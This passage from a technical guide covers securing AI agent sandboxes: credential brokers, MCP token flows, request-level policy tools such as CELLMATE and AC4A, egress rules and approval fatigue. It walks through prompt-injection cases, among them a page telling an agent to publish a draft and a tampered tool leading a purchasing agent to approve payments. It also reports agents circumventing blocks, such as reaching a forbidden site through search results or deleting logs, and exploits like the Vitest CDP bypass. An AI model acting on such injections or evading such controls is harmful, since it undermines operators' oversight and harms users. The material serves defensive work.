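The Australian guidance recommends giving each agent its own keys or certificates, keeping a register of them, and having services refuse any agent or key not on the register. It also recommends mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both ends prove their identity with certificates, so the harness can detect a false sandbox and the sandbox can detect a false harness.

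Fisher and Galluzzo report that people commonly give agents their own personal or work passwords. This makes it hard for the service to distinguish the agent from its user. The same problem arises when an agent runs under a developer's local account.

A live view needs two levels of permission, because many people may have a reason to watch an agent but few need to operate its browser. The server has to enforce this by discarding mouse and keyboard input from viewers. If the viewing page only hides the controls, someone can connect with another VNC program and send input anyway. Watching still requires a login, since the screen may show private data. A supervisor who takes control should get that permission for a limited time, and the harness should stop taking screenshots while the supervisor types a password.

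### Keep secrets where the sandbox cannot read them

Developers often pass keys to a program through environment variables, named settings that the program receives when it starts. Vercel warns that every program in a sandbox can read a key stored in an environment variable or a file. Malicious code can send a copy of the key to an outside server, and an attacker can use that copy long after the sandbox has stopped.

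The token that protects a control interface can leak in the same way. A service inside the sandbox has to recognise the token, and if it keeps a readable copy, the agent's shell may find it. The service can instead store a hash of the token and compare it with the hash of whatever a caller presents. Nobody can recover a long random token from its hash. A program with root access could still capture the token as it arrived. A relay outside the sandbox avoids this by checking the token before it forwards the command.

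The agent also needs to use outside services that require keys. A credential broker lets it use these services without seeing the keys. For example, when code in the sandbox needs data from a private GitHub repository, it sends an ordinary request without a key. The broker, which runs outside the sandbox, recognises the destination, adds the key and forwards the request. Cloudflare (2026) documents this arrangement, using GitHub as its example.

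Other companies' brokers differ in the details. Docker puts a placeholder in the sandbox, which can allow programs that require a key to run. Deno substitutes the real secret only in requests to hosts that the developer approved for that secret. Vercel separates whether to allow traffic from how to handle it, so an operator can allow requests to a website without attaching a credential to them. The operator can also limit a rule to certain paths or types of request on a site.

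The broker has to decrypt an encrypted request before it can add anything to it. The sandbox must therefore trust certificates that the broker issues, and the broker can read whatever passes through it. An attacker who took over the broker would get both the traffic and the keys.

E2B, a company that hosts sandboxes, has a broker that forwards a request even if it cannot find the secret the request needs, perhaps because a developer misspelled the secret's name. The broker leaves out the header that should have contained the secret and removes any header of the same name that the sandbox supplied, so code in the sandbox cannot substitute a different account's key. No secret leaks, but the developer gets no warning when the sandbox starts. If the destination also serves anonymous visitors, a research agent might receive only the public data and treat it as complete.

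A broker protects the key from being copied, but any program in the sandbox whose requests match the rules can still use the key. A malicious package could delete the GitHub repository if the key allows deletion. The key can also leak into the sandbox if an approved server includes the request's headers in its reply, as some debugging pages do. Vercel's *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* notes that adding a broker to an unsandboxed agent separates only the secrets and leaves everything else in one security context.

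### How a client gets an MCP token

MCP has a standard method for authenticating callers of tool servers on the web. It builds on OAuth, a widely used system that lets a program act for a user without being given the user's password. An authorization server handles the login and issues an access token, which the tool server checks.

Suppose the research company wants its agent to query a licensed statistics database through such a server. The harness is the MCP client, and it gets a token as follows:

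1. The harness contacts the tool server without a token. The server refuses the request and supplies the address of a document that identifies its authorization server.
2. The harness reads this document and the authorization server's own description, and records that server's identifier.
3. The harness presents a client ID, which identifies it to the authorization server. This can be an ID the two agreed in advance or a web address where the authorization server can look up the harness's details.
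4. The harness opens a browser page where an employee logs in and approves the access. Its request specifies the tool server it wants to use and includes the hash of a new random secret.
5. The authorization server sends a temporary code back through the browser. If the reply includes the server's identifier, the harness compares it with the one it recorded.
6. The harness exchanges the code and the random secret for an access token.
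7. The harness includes the token in every request to the tool server.

The secret in steps 4 and 6 is part of a protection called PKCE. The authorization server receives the secret's hash first and the secret later, and checks that they match. An attacker who intercepts the temporary code cannot exchange it, because they do not have the secret and cannot calculate it from the hash.

Checking the identifier in step 5 protects against a malicious authorization server that tries to collect codes issued by an honest one. The July 2026 version of the standard made this check mandatory for clients (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*), but authorization servers do not yet have to send the identifier, which leaves a gap. Tabata counts six such refinements in that version and regards them as established OAuth practice that MCP now makes explicit.

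### Why a token works at only one server

The harness may use many tool servers, and a malicious one could present the token it receives to another server, such as one that manages payroll. To prevent this, MCP requires the harness to specify the intended server when it requests a token, and requires each tool server to refuse any token that was not issued for it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that the full benefit depends on whether the authorization server supports issuing tokens for a specific server.

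The rule also applies to an honest tool server that relies on another service. If the statistics tool server needs to call the database company's own interface, it must obtain a separate token from that company's authorization server and must not forward the one it received from the harness.

Forwarding the token would be simpler, but if the database accepted a token meant for something else, someone who stole a token from one service could use it at others. The harness could also bypass any usage limits or checks in the tool server by going straight to the database. If something went wrong, the database's logs might attribute the requests to the wrong caller.

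Using a separate token creates a risk when the tool server has one fixed identity at the database company. Once an employee has approved that identity, the company's login page may store the approval in a cookie. An attacker could then register a new client with the tool server and trick the employee into clicking a link. Because of the cookie, the login page would not ask for approval again, and the attacker would get access in the employee's name. This makes the tool server a confused deputy, so the standard requires it to ask the user about each new client before sending the user to the database company's login page.

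MCP makes this system optional, so a tool server can follow the standard without requiring a login. Under the standard, servers that use stdio should take their credentials from the environment instead. If such a server runs inside the sandbox, this conflicts with keeping secrets out of it. An operator can move the server outside or have a broker supply its keys.

### How two hosting companies protect their sandboxes

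Authorizing a caller is simpler for a hosted sandbox's control interface than for an MCP server, because the customer who creates the sandbox also controls it, so nobody needs to approve access on a browser page. E2B and the cloud company Sufy both use a long-lived account key to obtain a token for one sandbox.

E2B's *Secured access* describes a controller inside the sandbox that runs commands and handles files. When a customer creates a sandbox with an account key, E2B returns an access token that each call to the controller must include. Sufy uses the same type of controller. A customer's program sends the account key to Sufy, which makes sure the sandbox is running and returns its address and a token for the controller.

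E2B introduced the token as an option in version 1.5.0 of its software development kits and turned it on by default in version 2.0.0. If the token isn't required, anyone who knows a sandbox's ID can control that sandbox. The ID is part of the sandbox's web address, so it may appear in logs and shared links. The MCP guidance forbids servers to make the same mistake of treating possession of an identifier, such as a shopping-cart number, as proof of who the caller is.

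Customers can still turn the protection off, and some may want to because their older custom templates do not support it until rebuilt. E2B advises against turning it off in production.

| System | How a caller gets the credential | What the credential opens |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | A user approves access, and an authorization server issues a token | One tool server |
| E2B | A program with the account key creates or connects to a sandbox | One sandbox's controller |
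| Sufy | A program with the account key connects to a sandbox | One sandbox's controller |
| Agent-Sandbox | The operator supplies an API key, or leaves the default in place | The server's whole interface |

The tokens at E2B and Sufy limit the harm if one leaks, but the account key can obtain a token for any of the customer's sandboxes, so it should stay in the harness and never enter a sandbox. According to E2B's *Access token deprecation*, E2B disabled an additional customer access token on 1 August 2026 for security reasons. The account key replaces it, so customers have fewer powerful credentials to protect.

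E2B's *Get the environment variables* documents a request that returns a sandbox's environment variables to anyone who has the sandbox's token. If a developer has stored a database password in those variables, a leaked token exposes the database as well as the sandbox.

### Official guidance on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working out how existing identity standards should apply to agents. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how organisations should issue and revoke its keys, and whether its identity should last for one task or longer.

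The paper lists MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE among the standards NIST might use. SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity. A supporting service can examine the program and where it runs before issuing its credentials, so the operator does not have to store a permanent password in the program's files. SPIFFE could suit a harness that starts on a different server each day.

NIST wants the project to demonstrate a working system and publish a practical guide. The project will begin with agents inside organisations and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. This scope covers a company that controls its own harness and sandboxes, but not a website trying to identify a stranger's shopping agent.

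Galluzzo (2026) said in a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, that the paper received more than 600 responses. NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, summarises the comments and invites more on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence). Operators therefore have recommendations and established standards to work from, but no finished NIST guide for agents.

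The draft *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) gives US agencies and cloud companies more specific advice on tokens. Fisher and Galluzzo refer readers to it and caution against asking a person to approve every request. People who see too many prompts start clicking "Allow" without reading them, so their approval is weak evidence of what they intended.

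### Credentials for the research agent

The research company can put a relay on the host machine, outside the container, and make it the only program that accepts connections from the harness's server. The harness and the relay identify each other with certificates, and the harness also presents a token that works only for the current session. Code in the container has no access to either credential.

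The relay passes shell commands through a pipe to a program in the container, so the shell needs no port of its own. The program runs the commands under a restricted account. The relay records which agent and session each command belongs to.

The browser needs a different account from the shell. A helper program under that account starts Chrome with a debugging pipe and receives commands from the relay through a Unix socket. The shell's account has no permission to open the socket, so a malicious package can no longer use the debugging port to send data out through the browser. The firewall should recognise the browser by its account, because the package could otherwise start a second copy of Chrome and send data out through that.

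The live view can use two more sockets, one for a view-only VNC service and one for a service that accepts input. Employees log in to the relay with their own company accounts, and the relay connects them to the view-only service. A supervisor who needs to log in to a website asks for control, which the relay grants for perhaps ten minutes while the harness pauses the agent. Neither the agent's credential nor the harness's opens the live view.

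The package proxy is harder to protect because its callers are inside the container. The agent's shell can probably read any key that the package installer can read. A broker on the host can add the key to requests instead. Each session has its own key, which permits only package downloads. This key identifies the container that sent a request, but it doesn't distinguish the installer from a malicious package in the same container, because the broker adds the same key for both. Staff who manage the proxy need a different credential, which the company keeps off the host.

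### A misled agent has a valid credential

Suppose a supervisor has logged the research agent's browser in to a publishing site, and the agent follows a prompt injection on a statistics page to post its unfinished analysis there. The harness sends the clicks with the correct certificate and token, so the relay accepts them no matter how often it checks those credentials.

The logs may not raise suspicion either. The Australian guidance describes a purchasing agent with broad access to payments and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The records show a trusted agent doing its usual work, which delays detection. Giving each agent its own identity would still help investigators find the agent responsible and cut off its access.

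A service can detect some misuse if requests also identify the person the agent is working for. In another example from the guidance, an employee outside the IT department asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. If its request had included the employee's identity, the system could have refused, since the employee had no right to delete the logs. The same check would not have stopped the post on the publishing site, because the supervisor was allowed to publish there.

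## How can an interface be limited to what the task needs?

An operator can limit which tools the model is given, which commands an interface accepts, which websites and records those commands may affect, and where network traffic may go. These limits still apply when an agent with valid credentials has been misled.

Suppose the research agent has to save a draft analysis on the publishing site where its supervisor has logged in. It doesn't need to publish articles, delete old ones or change the account's password, but the login permits all of these. Removing a "publish" tool from the model's list would not help if the agent could still click the site's Publish button. A firewall would not help either, because saving a draft and publishing it both send traffic to the same site. The company has to set the limit at a level where saving and publishing differ, and block any lower-level route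 around it.

### A raw channel bypasses the limits above it

Vitest, a framework for testing web software, had such a route. In its Browser Mode, tests run in a real browser while a program on the developer's machine does what a web page cannot, such as writing files. Two settings, allowWrite and allowExec, let the developer turn off writing and execution.

Vitest also passed CDP commands straight to the browser without checking either setting. The project's advisory, which GitLab reproduces, describes a test in which both settings were off and a client could still use CDP to make the browser download a file into the project folder and replace Vitest's configuration file. Vitest then reloaded that file and ran the code in it.

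An attacker could do this remotely if the developer had exposed Browser Mode to the network, because the page that ran the tests contained the token and other details needed to connect. OSV's *CVE-2026-53633* rates the severity 9.8 out of 10 and classifies the design errors as an exposed dangerous function and a missing authorization check. NIST's *CVE-2026-53633 Detail* lists 3.2.5, 4.1.8 and 5.0.0-beta.4 as the first safe versions.

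GitLab's *GHSA-p63j-vcc4-9vmv* (2026) describes a related flaw that did not involve CDP. Each of Browser Mode's own commands had to check the allowWrite setting itself, but several, including those for screenshots and file uploads, accepted a file path without checking it or confining the path to the project folder. A client could therefore read, overwrite or delete files elsewhere on the machine.

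### Filtering browser and shell commands

A relay in front of a browser can accept a few commands of its own, such as "open this page" and "click this link", and translate them into CDP. Callers then cannot send any CDP command that the developers left out. This is safer than inspecting each CDP message and blocking the dangerous ones, because a list of dangerous commands is hard to complete. In the Vitest flaw, for example, the command that sets the download folder looks harmless but can be used to replace a program's configuration. A relay with its own commands still has to check the details of each request, because a command that opens web addresses may also open local files.

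Shell commands are harder to filter. Many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write rules that let certain commands run without approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so a rule that allows Python lets the agent do almost anything without approval.

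A more careful list has a similar weakness. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that a harness can inspect a command before it starts but cannot monitor what the program does once it is running. A permitted program can therefore start a forbidden one. Operating system restrictions apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

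For a shell, the operator should focus on limiting the files and network addresses the shell's account can reach. NVIDIA's security team recommends blocking writes outside the agent's working folder. It also recommends blocking changes to the agent's configuration files inside that folder, even if a user approves them, because programs outside the sandbox may act on those files.

### Hiding dangerous tools until the task needs them

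An operator can also withhold a tool from the model until the task requires it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) treats every visible tool as temporary authority. An agent that summarises an email doesn't need tools that send or delete email. If those tools are available while it reads an attacker's message, only the model's refusal prevents their misuse.

Their design, risk-aware causal gating, chooses the visible tools again before each step. Every tool has a description of the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its risk and any authorization it requires. The gate works as follows:

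1. It searches for a chain of tools that leads from the facts already known to the user's goal.
2. If several chains would work, it picks the one with the lowest combined cost and risk.
3. It takes the next tool in that chain, but hides it if the tool is risky and its authorization is missing.
4. If this leaves nothing to show, it offers a tool that can obtain the authorization, such as one that confirms an email's recipient. If no trusted tool can do so, it asks for outside help.

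The score in step 2 is the sum of the tools' costs plus λ times the sum of their risk penalties. In the tests, each tool had a cost of 1, and the penalty was 0 for low risk, 1 for medium and 4 for high. The operator sets a higher λ to accept longer chains that avoid risky tools. If one high-risk step or four low-risk steps would reach the goal, the short chain scores 1 + 4λ and the long one scores 4, so the gate chooses the long chain when λ is above 0.75.

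Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 simulated office tasks with a library of 100 tools. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before the agent was authorized to use it. They wrote three prompt injections for each of those 80 tasks. In place of a model, they ran a simple program that followed an injection whenever the tool it named was visible to the program. The gate used λ = 2.

| Tools the agent could see | Average number of risky tools visible | Injections that succeeded |
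|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 100% |
| The ten that best matched the request's wording | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those it had enough information to run | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next tool on the shortest route to the goal | 0.20 | 25% |
| Risk-aware causal gating | 0.18 | 0% |

The zero result follows from the design, since the agent cannot call a tool that the harness neither offers nor accepts. The more informative result is that the agent still completed every task. With λ = 0.5, it failed the 20 tasks that had a risky shortcut, because the gate selected the shortcut and then hid the tool.

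Seven real language models gave the same results, 25% with the shortest-route filter and 0% with the gate. This agreement is weak evidence about the models, because the filter exposed the targeted tool in exactly 25% of trials and the researchers required the model to choose a tool where possible. A model that had few tools and could not decline had little chance to resist the injection.

The method also depends on who can grant authorization. When Iyer and Babu let injected text set the authorization facts, the success rate rose from 0% to 25%. Their test is lenient about this because it lets the tool that reads an email also record approval to delete it. They wrote the tasks, risk ratings and attacks themselves and have not tried the method on an independent test. The gate also does not check how the agent uses a tool once the tool is visible, so an injection could still change the recipient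 of an authorized email.

### Checking what the browser asks a website to do

Hiding tools works poorly for a browser agent because the same click tool can open an article or delete it. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that limits on individual browser actions were also easy to get around. When an agent was blocked from going directly to a site, it found the site through a search engine and clicked the result.

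CELLMATE instead checks the requests the browser sends. A click alone doesn't identify the action it triggers, but on a shopping site the resulting request goes to a particular address, such as the one for placing an order. The website's developers, or a third party the user trusts, write an "agent sitemap" that matches requests to actions such as viewing a cart or placing an order. They also write policies that allow an action, deny it or allow it under a condition, such as a total below $50.

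When the user gives the agent a task, a language model picks the sites the task needs and the smallest suitable set of policies. The model sees the task and the policy descriptions but no web pages, so a malicious page cannot influence its choices. The user confirms these choices, and a browser extension then checks every request and refuses those to unrelated sites by default.

Even a simple spending limit can fail. An agent with a $50 limit could place two $49 orders, so CELLMATE can also count orders. The price on the page may be out of date if the agent changes the quantity and checks out immediately, so a separate program slows down rapid actions.

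The researchers tested how well models chose policies for 209 shopping, travel and software-development tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the correct set for 207, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 204 and GPT-5.1 for 201. One model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart. Others granted permissions the task did not need or left out ones that it did. The models were less reliable when they also had to fill in limits such as a maximum price. On 32 shopping tasks, they got both the policies and the limits right 81% to 97% of the time.

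The researchers tested enforcement with two tasks on GitLab's website, commenting on an issue and upvoting one. They scripted 12 attacks, such as deleting a project or stealing an access token, to imitate an agent that an attacker fully controlled. CELLMATE blocked all 12. This is good evidence that the extension enforces its rules, but every attack needed an action that the policy excluded. An attacker could still have posted harmful comments during the commenting task, which required permission to comment.

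Loading a series of GitLab pages took 13.9 seconds without CELLMATE and 14.9 to 16.0 seconds with it, depending on the sitemap's size. This is a small delay for an agent that spends much of its time waiting for a model to respond.

CELLMATE has two gaps that matter for sandboxes. It does not interpret WebSocket messages, which some sites use for live editing. It also assumes that the agent cannot use the browser's developer tools. An open debugging port would break that assumption, and a CDP client might then be able to interfere with the extension or copy the login cookies.

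### Setting permissions on records

CELLMATE can block a request for a calendar page, but it does not hide one month on a page that shows several. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the records themselves. The same permission applies whether the agent calls a calendar's programming interface or views the calendar in a browser.

Each permission combines a record, or group of records, with an action such as reading or creating. Records form a hierarchy, so permission to read events from 2026 covers every month of that year. It does not allow the agent to create an event.

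Suppose a user has let an agent read January's calendar entries, and the agent requests entries from 1 January to 15 February. The calendar's "permission function" works out which permissions the request needs. Its developer may have chosen to round up to whole months, in which case the request needs all of January and February. A "difference function" then subtracts what the user has granted, which leaves February, so AC4A refuses the request and shows the user the missing permission.

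For a browser agent, AC4A uses a configuration file that links parts of each page to records and actions. Before the agent sees a page, AC4A covers the parts that the agent has no permission to use. For example, an agent that may read but not create events sees the calendar, but the button for saving an event is covered.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A with a game and with a flight booking that involved Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read June's calendar could not read July's or add an event. It could search for flights but could not book one or read the credit card until the user granted each permission. The demonstrations show that the design can work on real applications, but the researchers triggered the forbidden requests themselves and did not measure how often AC4A blocked legitimate work or missed an attack.

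AC4A's main weakness is the upkeep of its functions and configuration files. It relies on them being correct, so if the calendar's function wrongly reported that the example request needed only January, the agent would also receive the February entries. A page redesign can make a configuration file out of date, and AC4A does not cover any part of a page that the file does not mention. The covers hide content on the screen but may not remove it from the page, in which case a program with direct CDP access could still read it.

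AC4A's permissions also last until the user removes them. An agent with permission to change one event on a certain day could later delete another event on that day. The system has no direct way to express a limit such as "purchases under $200".

### Limiting where traffic can go

Network rules are less precise than rules about records, but they apply to every program in the sandbox, including a script or malicious package that bypasses Chrome's URL lists.

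An egress allowlist limits a sandbox's outbound connections to listed destinations. NVIDIA considers such controls mandatory because they make it harder for an attacker to send stolen data out of the sandbox or control it remotely. It recommends narrow lists, with human approval for other connections and a company-wide blocklist that employees cannot override.

The allowlist should also cover DNS lookups. A program can put stolen data in the name it looks up, and the request may reach a DNS server the attacker runs. NVIDIA recommends allowing only trusted DNS servers. A trusted server may still forward a request for the attacker's domain, so it should refuse names not on the allowlist.

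A filter that checks only the destination's name often allows too much, as OpenAI's package proxy showed. If the publishing site is on the list of allowed destinations, the filter allows every action there, including logging in to an attacker's account and posting data to it. Allowing only certain paths and types of request is safer, but the filter must then decrypt the traffic, as a credential broker does.

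### Who writes the policy?

All these designs need someone to decide what a task requires. Website developers know what each request does, but they may have little reason to write a sitemap for other people's agents. A company can write policies for the few sites its agent uses regularly. For open-ended tasks, researchers have tried letting users or models decide.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of controlling what an AI assistant may do. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending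 money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who approved each action and 54% for those with a model's help. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. They may have wanted some of these actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan assigned some later participants only to the group that wrote rules, which makes the comparison less reliable than if assignment had been fully random.

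A rule about deletion also needs a list of the tools that can delete things. Yan had a language model sort 120 tools into categories such as deletion, based on their descriptions. If a user had forbidden a category, the model's errors would have let through 14% of the tools that belonged in it. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. Yan did not test descriptions written to deceive the model.

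Instead of writing rules, developers can have a model judge each action as it comes up, but its answers vary. In *MetaPermit*, Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked a model 50 authorization questions 20 times each. The model gave the same answer every time for only 32% of the questions.

MetaPermit asks the model narrower questions, such as whether a payment's recipient matches the user's request, and applies fixed rules to the answers. This raised the share of questions that received the same decision every time, but only to 42%. It also makes errors easier to trace, because the operator can see which answer led to the decision.

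MetaPermit stopped the attacks in the main tests but also prevented useful work. With the model Qwen3-235B, the attack success rate fell from 26% to zero, and the task completion rate fell from 62% to 50%. On shopping tasks, completion fell from 45% to 9%. Operators who see such a drop may be tempted to loosen the rules or turn them off.

A model that makes these decisions is safest when it works only from the user's request. CELLMATE chooses policies this way, and *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives an agent's authority from the authenticated request and checks each call against that authority just before the call runs. A web page can then influence what the agent attempts, but it cannot directly expand the agent's permissions. The model can still misread the request.

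### Can a person check each action?

Many products ask the user to approve actions one at a time instead of relying on a detailed policy. When there are many prompts, people stop reading them closely, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands may have been safe, so this figure alone does not show that users were careless.

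A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research company and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that classifies each action, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline.

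Anthropic sells the product and published these results when it made automatic review the default. The testers may also have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own files. But the difference is large, and the decline during a session is consistent with fatigue. The reviewer still missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, so the sandbox needs limits that still apply when a reviewer makes a mistake. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

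Yan's participants refused a much larger share of unwanted actions, perhaps because they saw at most 18 prompts, written in plain language. Many real prompts are less clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not make the effect clear, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. Some reports involved both problems.

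*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which even a clear description of an agent's next action is not enough for a reviewer to judge it. A user asks the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but a prompt injection leads it to copy full invoice records into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

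The researchers showed 80 volunteers requests like this in one of four formats:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
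| The same information, arranged to show the combined result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, but people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests even with the best format. The study was too small to show that arranging the information differently led to safer decisions. Better prompts also took about twice as long to answer, which would be hard to sustain for dozens of actions an hour.

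*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents try to find another way when a request is refused. Users who approve a similar request later may be tired or in a hurry, so a product should not treat repeated approval as a sign of growing trust.

NVIDIA recommends requiring new approval each time an agent tries to cross a boundary, because an attacker could exploit an approval that the system remembers. Applying this rule to routine work would cause more fatigue, so NVIDIA combines it with approval-free access to ordinary files in the working folder, a short list of specific exceptions, and prohibitions that no approval can override. People then see fewer prompts and can spend more time on each.

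### A policy for the research agent

Suppose the company asks its agent to compare unemployment figures from two national statistics offices and save a draft on the publishing site. The company already has separate accounts for the shell and browser, and a relay that handles commands. It adds a web filter on the host machine and makes the browser send all its traffic through it. The filter can read encrypted requests because the browser trusts the filter's certificate. Code in the container cannot switch the filter off, as it could a browser extension.

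| Level | Allowed | Refused | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Open pages, click, type, take screenshots, run analysis scripts | Managing sandboxes or credentials | Harness |
| Browser commands | The few commands needed for those browser tools | Raw CDP, reading cookies, changing download settings, opening local files | Relay and browser helper |
| Websites | Read pages on the two statistics sites; view and save drafts on the publishing site | Publishing, deleting, changing account settings, WebSockets and all other sites | Web filter |
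| Files | Read and write in the working folder | Configuration files and the browser's data | Operating system |
| Network | Browser to the web filter; package installer to the package proxy | All other connections, including direct DNS lookups | Firewall |

The supervisor publishes the finished article from a separate computer, so the agent never needs permission to publish.

The agent first requests a click on a link to a table of unemployment figures. The harness recognises the click tool and sends the request to the relay with its credentials. The relay accepts the command, and the helper in the container translates it into CDP. Chrome then requests the page from the statistics site. The web filter allows this request because the site is on its list and the request only reads a page.

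Now suppose the page contains a prompt injection instructing the agent to publish its draft immediately. The agent opens the publishing site and asks to click "Publish". The harness and relay accept the click because they have no information about what the button does. When Chrome sends the request, the web filter identifies it as a publishing action, blocks it and records the attempt. The harness tells the agent that this task does not include publishing.

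If the agent tries another route through its shell, the firewall stops its scripts from contacting the publishing site, and the shell's account cannot send commands to the browser. If the site used the same address for saving and publishing, the filter would also have to read the contents of each request to tell the two actions apart.

The policy does not stop the agent from putting false figures in the draft, because the agent is allowed to edit the text. The supervisor has to compare the figures with the original tables before publishing.

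## When should an interface be removed?

An operator should remove an interface that no current task needs. An interface still in use may also need to be removed if it cannot authenticate its callers, if the least access it can grant is more than the task needs, if a narrower interface could do the same job, or if it puts untrusted content beside a privileged service. Before removing an interface for any of these four reasons, the operator can try to repair or isolate it.

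Unlike setting the limits in the research company's policy, removing an interface doesn't depend on staff configuring settings correctly and keeping them up to date. It also gets rid of any undiscovered flaws in the interface.

### Five tests for removal

An interface should be removed when no current task needs it, because it gives attackers an opportunity without benefiting the operator. For example, OpenAI's containers could reach the administrative routes of their package proxy, although installing packages never required this access. Teams often keep an interface in case a later task needs it, but they can usually restore it then. Emergency controls are an exception. A stop button should stay even though no task uses it, because it is too late to build one during an incident. It should be on a channel the agent cannot use.

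An interface should be removed if it cannot authenticate callers, because it cannot give a supervisor more power than a malicious package. The operator can keep it if another program checks callers first and cannot be bypassed. An interface that is safe for anyone to use can also stay, such as a status page that reports only whether the sandbox is running.

One reason to remove an interface is that the smallest amount of access it can grant is more than the task needs. When a user approves a debugging session in Chrome 144, the agent gets access to the whole browser profile, even if the task concerns one page. Sometimes the operator can reduce what the interface exposes instead of removing it. For example, full control of a browser is much less dangerous if the browser has no logins. Chrome 136 partially removed an interface in this way by disabling remote debugging only for the default profile.

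*A narrower substitute exists.* Anthropic's *When to use desktop and web connectors* recommends remote connectors for cloud services such as Slack, and desktop extensions for tools that need something on the user's computer, such as local files. An agent that only posts messages to Slack therefore does not need a tool server on a laptop. But a substitute with less access to the computer can send more data to outside companies. In its instructions for local tool servers, Perplexity, an AI search company, recommends them for financial and health records because they send less data to the company. An operator has to compare where each tool sends data as well as what it can do.

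One reason to remove an interface is that it puts untrusted content beside a privileged service. AutoJack worked because a browser that opened strangers' pages shared a machine with a service that could start programs. If tasks need both, the operator can put them on separate machines. The operator can also remove the agent's access and keep the person's. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*, an employee can still read a blocked site by typing its address into the built-in browser, but Claude's tools do not work there.

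### Comet could start programs on the user's computer

Perplexity's Comet browser has a built-in agent. In September 2025, TestingCatalog's *Perplexity Comet to get local MCPs unlocking file access and app control* reported that the company was preparing to let this agent use local tool servers to work with files and desktop applications. The browser has to start these servers as programs, so an interface for adding them can be used to run commands, as happened with the MCP Inspector and AutoGen Studio.

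On 19 November 2025, the browser security company SquareX reported finding such an interface in the released version of Comet. *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* describes an API that let a built-in extension run any command on the user's computer. Comet had two built-in extensions, one that carried out the agent's actions and one that collected browser data. Neither appeared in the browser's list of extensions, and users could not turn them off.

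Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet* explains that the agent extension received its tasks from Perplexity's servers through the browser's side panel. Only pages on perplexity.ai and its subdomains could communicate with the extensions. SquareX argued that this made every user's computer depend on the security of Perplexity's websites and staff. An attacker who got a script into one of those sites might be able to use the API. The security company Hacktron found that a Comet extension accepted messages from any perplexity.ai subdomain, so a flaw in even a minor site could let an attacker send it messages.

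### SquareX and Perplexity disagreed about consent

SquareX's researchers turned on Comet's developer mode and manually installed a fake copy of the data-collecting extension. Through this copy, they got the agent extension to run ransomware. They did not demonstrate an attack through a Perplexity website.

Perplexity told SecurityWeek that SquareX's claim of a vulnerability in the Comet browser was "fake security research" (*SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*). In TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*, Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer stressed that a person had to turn on developer mode and load the malware by hand. Dwyer also said that users had to consent when they set up a local tool server, that they specified the command themselves, and that Comet asked them to confirm any further commands.

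SquareX replied that Comet never asked its researchers for permission and that three outside researchers had repeated the attack. Nishant Sharma, SquareX's head of security research, said in Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity's Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* that the fake extension let the team show what the API could do without breaking into Perplexity. Sharma expected real attackers to exploit a website flaw or intercept network traffic, which would require less from the user.

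Both accounts of consent could be true. If Comet requested approval only in its settings screens, an extension that called the API directly would have bypassed that request, much as CDP commands bypassed Vitest's settings.

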